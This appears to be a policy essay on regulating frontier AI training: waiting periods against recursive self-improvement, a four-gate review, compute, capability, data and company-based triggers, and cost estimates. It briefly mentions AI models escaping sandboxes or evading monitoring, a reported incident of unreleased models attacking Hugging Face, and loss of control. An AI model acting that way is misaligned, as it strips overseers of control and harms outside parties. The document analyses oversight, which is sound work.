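Amodei would let American states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. His June proposals were modeled on aircraft inspection. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that they covered developers that trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. The November principles bring much of the scrutiny forward to the start of training.

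The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors with less and less human help. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with exceptions for safety and security research. A simple model shows what such a wait does. Suppose the next generation takes W months of research at the pace people manage alone. The old model multiplies that pace by s₀ and the new one by s₁. If researchers must use the old model for the first w months, and haven't finished by then, the total time is

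T = w + (W − s₀w) / s₁

Without the wait it would be W / s₁, so the wait adds w × (1 − s₀/s₁).

If W = 12, s₀ = 2 and s₁ = 4, the next generation arrives in 3 months without a wait and in 4.5 months with a 90-day wait. A 14-day wait adds only about a week. If the new model instead multiplied the pace by 24, the next generation would arrive in two weeks without a wait and in just over three months with a 90-day wait. The rule therefore adds the most delay when progress would otherwise be fastest.

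### Objections to the principles

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, thinks the proposed waits are too short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. He has some support from the first example, where the old model alone would have needed 6 months and the new generation comes sooner even with the 90-day wait. A company could also try to avoid the wait by making each new model only slightly better than the last, unless the law counted the accumulated gain.

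Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to any case-by-case review. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so companies would carry on much as before "with a stamp of approval". Their objection applies to any early review, even one much stricter than Amodei's, and is a good reason not to treat approval as proof of safety. But reviewers can find an insecure sandbox or a dataset full of viral genomes without a complete theory of danger, and developers can fix both. Someone who thinks the unknown dangers outweigh these fixable ones will still prefer a ceiling. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a temporary pause on advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

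Others doubt the reports would mean much. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of risk assessments, but doesn't see how to write the requirement to prevent companies from complying in form only. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and kept another alongside it.

It is also unclear whether the industry wants such a law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, agrees with much of the essay but says Anthropic has so far supported only one federal bill, which would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei worries at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and shut out new rivals.

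### Choosing who decides

American officials have already restricted models without a dedicated law. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The government lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal talks. The process was quick, but the company had no settled procedure to rely on and the public couldn't see the government's reasons.

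A second option is an industry body under government supervision, like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in the summer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Such a body could hire experts at industry salaries and update technical rules quickly. But it would be a poor choice for deciding whether one of its main members must stop a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

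Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead. Setting one up would take longer, but an agency can demand information, protect it and answer to a court. It would probably be best for an industry body to draft test methods and embedded evaluators to gather evidence, while only the agency could order a long halt or refuse permission.

### A review with four gates

A full procedure could require a project to get clearance at four points. The time limits below are based on the FDA's 30 days and Amodei's 60 to 90, but a legislature could reasonably choose others.

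| Gate | Evidence | Who decides | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, before pretraining | Purpose, data sources, scan results, and tests of any model that produced training data | The agency, with specialist advice on biology and chemistry | 30 days; without an objection, the project proceeds | Independent panel, within 14 days |
| Pilot, before the full run | Results at several sizes, forecasts, plans for protecting the weights, and limits for stopping | The agency, advised by embedded evaluators | 30 days, overlapping with the data gate where possible; without an objection, the project proceeds | New pilot results, which the agency must answer in 14 days, then the panel |
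| Mid-training, including reinforcement learning | Checkpoint tests, loss compared with the forecast, samples of behaviour, and incident records | Evaluators can order a short halt; only the agency can extend it | 72 hours, then up to 30 days for each agency order | Panel, within 5 days; the halt stays in force |
| Internal use | Tests with tools, a safety case, and attempts to escape the sandbox or evade monitoring | The agency | 30 days for ordinary use; 60 to 90 before the model helps to build a stronger one | Panel, then a court; the limits stay in force |

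At the data gate, the agency will rarely need to refuse a project outright. It can instead ask the developer to remove a dataset or find out more about the model that wrote the synthetic text. A legislature could apply only this gate to small chemical and biological design tools.

The pilot gate is most useful for getting the developer and the agency to agree on when to stop. The developer states in advance how far the loss may depart from the forecast and which test scores would halt the run. The agency approves those limits before anyone spends the large budget. If the developer later changes the data or doubles the reinforcement learning, it has to return to the relevant gate, but the agency can't reopen the other gates without new evidence. Without that limit on the agency, companies would face Shoreham's problem at every stage.

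Mid-training decisions have to be much faster. A run that stays within its limits should continue without waiting for approval. If it goes outside them, the embedded team can stop it for three days, which gives them time to look at the records without ruining the company if the alarm was false. Emergencies should trigger an automatic pause, because an agent breaking out of its sandbox could do a lot of damage in three days.

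At the first two gates, a developer can go ahead if the agency misses its deadline, as in a drug trial. At the last gate, before internal use, a missed deadline shouldn't count as permission, because by then the model exists and may be able to do harm. The agency would have to explain each missed deadline in public, and the panel could order it to decide. Meanwhile, safety researchers could study the model in a sandbox without internet access. Anthropic's 14-day rule has a similar exemption for safety work.

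Approvals also need to be open to appeal. A company will challenge a refusal, but nobody has an obvious reason to challenge a careless approval. The embedded evaluators should therefore be able to file a public objection to an approval and take it to the same panel.

### Cost, secrecy, capture and scarce reviewers

The cost of a halt depends mainly on whether the chips sit idle. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, so a 72-hour halt costs about $14 million and a 30-day one $144 million. The company can reduce this by using the chips to serve customers. The data and pilot gates cost much less, because their 30 days can overlap with preparations for the run. Falling behind competitors may hurt the company more than idle chips do. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law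 that binds all American companies reduces this disadvantage, but not against rivals abroad.

The need for secrecy is a much better reason to limit what the public sees than to limit what the reviewer sees. Drug companies give the FDA confidential manufacturing details, and American law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. The AI agency could inspect weights and data on the company's computers, so that no copies leave the company. Evaluators could agree to wait a set period before working for a rival. Published decisions should give reasons and show where the company has removed material, as METR's agreement with Anthropic allows.

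Capture is harder to prevent, partly because the people who understand frontier training mostly work, or hope to work, for the companies that do it. The agency, not the company, should choose the evaluators, pay them from an industry levy and rotate them between companies. This wouldn't remove the industry's influence. Fees from drug companies pay for much of the FDA's drug review, and critics have complained about that for decades. To meet Le Pogam's objection, the law should confine the agency to defined safety grounds and give start-ups the same right of appeal as Anthropic.

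A shortage of reviewers may be the biggest limit at first. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit had six days at OpenAI's offices. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' results often missed key details or were overconfident. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier company, and that large banks get teams of resident examiners.

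By a rough estimate, the agency could probably staff the reviews if few projects enter the procedure. Suppose the data gate takes 15 working days of one reviewer's time, the pilot gate 25, mid-training 60 and internal use 80. Twenty projects a year would then take 3,600 working days, or about 16 full-time reviewers. Resident teams of 12 at each of five companies would add 60 people. With 200 projects a year, the agency would need more than 160 reviewers, not counting resident teams, and would have to hire them from the same small group of experts that the companies are trying to recruit.

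## How would rules that combine scale, capability and early review treat the same projects?

A review with four gates still needs a rule for which projects must go through it. Most detailed proposals combine several criteria, but they differ over whether a project has to meet all of them or just one. The differences are easiest to see by applying several rules to the same few projects.

### Compute first, then capability tests

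Heim and Koessler would add a second stage to their compute filter, in which capability thresholds determine which safeguards a developer needs. They compare this to American environmental assessments, which check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before studying the risk in detail. EU law similarly classifies online platforms as very large if they have at least 45 million monthly users.

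They also suggest that regulators could set the compute threshold about ten times lower than they otherwise would, to account for future improvements in post-training.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside Amodei's June proposals, has a narrower first stage that covers only developers that exceed 10^25 FLOP in training and meet its criterion for AI revenue or research spending. These companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. An independent evaluator would then publish a review of each company's risk assessment. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense later if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

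The framework's enforcement powers mostly concern deployment. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it had corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Risk reports would cover a model that the company uses only internally if it is substantially riskier than the models customers can use. As one safeguard against overreach, Anthropic suggests that the agency act only on defined violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant danger, and not on its own view of the risk. Amodei's November principles go further by letting the authorities block training.

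OpenAI published its proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure models, define thresholds or qualify assessors. A legislature that adopts a two-stage rule before anyone has built the second stage will in practice have little more than a compute threshold.

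### All of the criteria or any of them

A developer has to meet both of Anthropic's conditions to be covered, which keeps the number of covered companies low. Brundage and colleagues instead raise the possibility of "multiple sufficient thresholds", one for general capability and others for particular dangers, any one of which would be enough.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose one trigger catches a share a of dangerous projects and another catches a share b, independently of the first. A rule that requires both catches a × b of them. A rule that requires either one catches

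1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a is 60% and b is 80%, the first rule catches 48% of dangerous projects and the second catches 92%. By the same formulas, if the triggers catch 30% and 10% of harmless projects, the first rule catches 3% of them and the second catches 37%.

Real triggers aren't independent. Compute and general ability triggers tend to catch the same models, so a rule that applies when either is met adds fewer new cases than the formula suggests. A data trigger overlaps less with a compute trigger, so combining those two should add more.

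A two-stage rule tests only models that exceed the compute threshold, so a model must meet both triggers before the rule applies. Testing can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but it can't identify a dangerous one below it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that lawmakers decide what a rule should achieve before choosing its threshold, such as training compute or number of users. It also recommends making obligations proportionate to risk. A legislature could follow this advice by, for instance, requiring a short disclosure when a project meets any one trigger, but a halt only when it meets several.

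### Duties on companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would regulate large AI developers as companies. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

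With a spending trigger, regulators wouldn't have to decide whether a failed training run counts towards the compute total, or when a modified model becomes a new one. They could also deal with dangers that no model test would reveal, such as a poorly guarded research secret or an employee who sabotages safety systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that capability triggers give companies a reason not to run tests, because a worrying result would bring them under the law. A spending trigger covers a company whatever its test results, so the company gains less by skipping tests.

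They give an example of a danger that most rules about individual models would miss. A company has one highly autonomous model that contains no information about making biological threats, and a much weaker model trained on hazardous, non-public biological data. Neither model may look especially dangerous alone, but the two could be dangerous together. A regulator that examines the whole company is more likely to notice the danger.

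A company might try to evade regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from developers behind the frontier. One of their compromises is to regulate the whole company once it has trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP.

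The proposed industry body modelled on FINRA would also regulate companies. According to Lawfare, its rules would legally bind all frontier AI developers, so it too would need a definition of a frontier developer.

### Definitions that follow the best models

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. The definition depends on ability rather than spending or compute, so it excludes a huge but mediocre model.

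The number of systems the rule covers depends on how fast AI improves. If progress slowed, last year's best model would be almost as good as this year's, and very few systems would qualify. Faster progress would bring more systems under the rule. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically skilled regulators could correct some mistakes by granting quick exemptions.

Heim and Koessler describe a compute-based version that always sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be above 10^25. A dangerous model can drop out of scope when better ones overtake it, as with designation under the EU's AI Act. Relative definitions are therefore better for discovering new dangers than for controlling known ones.

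### Lower thresholds or data triggers for hazardous fields

A law can set a lower compute threshold for a dangerous field, as the revoked US order did for biology. Heim and Koessler are unsure that this makes sense for biological design tools. These tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many developers. Data quality matters much more to what the tools can do, and researchers haven't established good scaling laws for them.

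A trigger based on the data fits these tools better. The law would list hazardous kinds of data, and any project that used them would need a review, whatever its size. The rule depends on developers declaring their data honestly, although access controls such as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would give a regulator a second way to find out who is using the hazardous data.

### A threshold on automated AI research

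In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. The following month, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a definition of pacing. The first step is to specify which automated research activities could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to other work, such as serving more customers, building new applications, or researching safety and society's defences.

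This threshold applies to an activity, not to a model or a company, and crossing it doesn't lead to a general halt. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to draft guidelines that include the thresholds and the amount of human oversight automated research needs. IFP doesn't think the evidence justifies applying them yet. It cites METR's estimate that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, but notes that Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in general capability as of August 2026.

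IFP doesn't propose figures for the thresholds, but it wants companies to publish information that includes how often people review the AI's work and how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed. A regulator could base a threshold on either. But IFP opposes a legal duty to publish this information, so the thresholds could depend on figures that companies are free to withhold. Its suggestion that CAISI place staff inside the companies would reduce that problem.

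Congress is considering a lighter response to the same danger. According to IFP, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill, would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. Crossing this capability threshold would lead only to a report.

### Five invented projects

Each of these projects is difficult for at least one rule:

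- **Giant model.** A company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but a poor training method leaves it with ordinary abilities. It is harmless by the standards of its time.
- **Distilled model.** A start-up trains a model with 10^24 FLOP on the output of a frontier model, and it learns to carry out serious cyberattacks.
- **Protein model.** A university group uses 10^23 FLOP to train a design tool on data that include how mutations help viruses spread.
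- **Image generator.** A small open-source team trains on web images that nobody has checked, and some of them show child sexual abuse.
- **Internal research model.** A company uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that can do most of its AI research. It never plans to release the model.

The compute ceiling in this comparison bans training above 10^25 FLOP. The capability threshold requires developers to test general-purpose models for a list of dangerous abilities before release. The data-triggered review applies before training to projects that use hazardous biological or chemical data, unchecked web images or a frontier model's output. Under the two-stage rule, developers must notify a regulator before training with more than 10^25 FLOP, then run capability tests before using the model internally or releasing it.

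| Project | Compute ceiling | Capability threshold | Data-triggered review | Two-stage rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant model | Needless case: banned before training | Tested and cleared after training | Not selected, correctly | Needless case, but a mild one: notice before training, cleared by tests |
| Distilled model | Missed | Caught after training, before release | Caught before training, if the start-up declares its source | Missed |
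| Protein model | Missed | Missed, because it isn't general-purpose | Caught before training | Missed |
| Image generator | Missed | Missed | Caught before training | Missed |
| Internal research model | Caught before training | Missed, because the company never releases it | Missed | Notice before training; caught by tests before internal use |

The two-stage rule misses the same three dangerous projects as the ceiling, because both start from compute. It improves on the ceiling by letting the giant model go ahead. The data-triggered review catches all three of the small projects but misses the internal research model, whose data look ordinary. (These projects are awkward on purpose, so the number of misses in each column doesn't show how often a rule would fail in practice.)

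Small changes to the rules or the projects would alter some results. A capability threshold that also applied to internal use would cover the internal research model, though only after training. The university group could have avoided the revoked US order's biology threshold by stopping training at exactly 10^23 FLOP.

The result for the distilled model depends partly on which compute is counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting the teacher models used in distillation. Including the compute from the teacher's own training would put the distilled model above 10^25 FLOP, along with every harmless model distilled from the same teacher.

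A company-based rule would almost certainly cover the giant model and the internal research model. At 40% of an H100's rated speed and $2 per chip-hour, one run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP costs about $400 million, so a company that can afford it probably spends over $1 billion a year on research. The start-up, the university group and the open-source team would be exempt. The relative definition from Brundage and colleagues would cover the internal research model but not the giant model. It would cover the distilled model only if that model's general abilities were also close to the frontier. IFP's thresholds concern only the internal research model.

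### How many projects each rule would cover

Published counts give a rough idea of the regulator's workload, but they aren't strictly comparable because some are of companies and others are of models or tools.

| Possible trigger | Approximate number covered |
|---|---|
| Being a frontier developer in the US | 5 to 10 companies |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 81 models by the end of 2028 |
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 165 models by the end of 2028 |
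| More than 10^23 FLOP | Over 200 models at an early count |
| Being a leading biological design tool | 57 tools, 13 of them of greatest concern |

The first figure comes from Ball and Ramakrishnan. The others come from the model counts and the biological risk index discussed earlier, and the figures for 2028 are projections. Anthropic's framework would cover fewer models than a 10^25 FLOP threshold alone because it includes a revenue and spending test. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* also describes the framework's coverage as small.

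A data trigger could affect many more people, most of them in universities, start-ups and open-source projects. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups might not launch their products if they can't go through even a basic audit. A light review would have to cost much less than an audit.

Suppose 1,000 small projects a year have to file a short declaration of their purpose and data, which takes half a day. If staff cost $500 a day, each declaration costs $250. Suppose also that 5% of the projects use listed data and need a full data review, which takes the developer ten days. Each review costs $5,000, and the developer may also have to wait up to 30 days.

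If reading each of the 1,000 declarations takes an hour and each of the 50 full data reviews takes 15 working days, the agency would need 875 working days a year, or about four people. Giving all 1,000 projects a full review would take 15,000 days, or nearly 70 people, and would needlessly delay the other 950 projects.

A $5,000 review would be a modest expense for the protein model, which would cost about $140,000 to train at the same chip speed and price as before. A university group might find the 30-day wait harder to accept than the fee. Relative to training costs, the declaration is much more expensive for very small projects. The 26-minute fine-tuning run in *s1* would cost about $14 in chip time, so a $250 declaration would cost almost 18 times as much as the training.

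The law should therefore require no filings from projects that use no listed data. It could also let teams rely on checks that others have already done. If the maintainers of a public image dataset have it scanned once, as LAION did with Re-LAION-5B, every team that uses that version could cite the result. The open-source team would then need a review only if it collected its own images or used an unchecked dataset.

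Such a law may also be more likely to pass if it imposes a light burden. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the most demanding state proposals on frontier AI failed to gain support, while modest ones that resembled existing company practice became law.

### Acting in time without missing small projects

Supporters of a pause object that capability rules take effect only after the dangerous model exists. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who don't argue for a pause, agree that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to measure. According to IFP, neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that its unreleased models attacked Hugging Face in July.

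Critics of a ceiling reply that it doesn't cover smaller dangerous projects. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall more than a hundredfold to stop the protein model, and would then ban hundreds of other models. A ceiling that applied only to general-purpose models would still have to fall about tenfold every two years to keep up with the slowest published rate of efficiency gains.

Both arguments are sound, and neither rebuts the other. A two-stage rule doesn't satisfy critics of a ceiling, because it misses the same small projects a ceiling does. Combining a company-based trigger with capability tests satisfies supporters of a pause only if the company's duties begin before training.

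One combination that meets both objections is a ceiling for the largest runs and a data-triggered review for everything else. Before training began, it would stop the internal research model and review the distilled model, the protein model and the image generator. The ceiling wouldn't have to fall far enough to cover specialised tools, because the data trigger would send them to review. But the ceiling would still ban the giant model, and it would have to keep falling as developers of general-purpose models became more efficient.

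A second combination replaces the fixed ceiling with one that rises in steps. Companies above a spending threshold would need clearance before each large run, and could use at most, say, three times the compute of the largest run that had passed every test. They would also test checkpoints and stop training if a result crossed an agreed limit. Small projects would face the same data-triggered review as in the first combination.

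The steps wouldn't delay a successful developer much. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, or 25-fold in two years, and three threefold steps allow 27-fold growth. A developer whose models kept passing would need about three clearances in two years. If a model failed, its developer couldn't take the next step until it had fixed the problem. The giant model could go ahead if earlier runs had gone well. The internal research model would face a pilot review, checkpoint tests and another test before the company used it.

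This second combination only partly addresses the pause advocates' concerns. A dangerous ability could appear within a single step, or during reinforcement learning that adds little to the compute total, and the tests might not reveal it. People who expect checkpoints to give some warning will probably prefer the steps, but those who expect sudden and undetectable dangers will still prefer the fixed ceiling, even though it also bans harmless models.

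Under either combination, the start-up could avoid the data trigger by hiding where its distilled model's training data came from. The owner of the teacher model may notice, because distillation usually takes a very large number of queries. Anthropic wants large developers to watch for unauthorised distillation and set up channels for reporting it to the agency and to one another. A report could trigger a review of the start-up's project even if the start-up had declared nothing. This monitoring wouldn't help if the teacher were an open-weight model, because the start-up could run its own copy without the owner seeing the queries.
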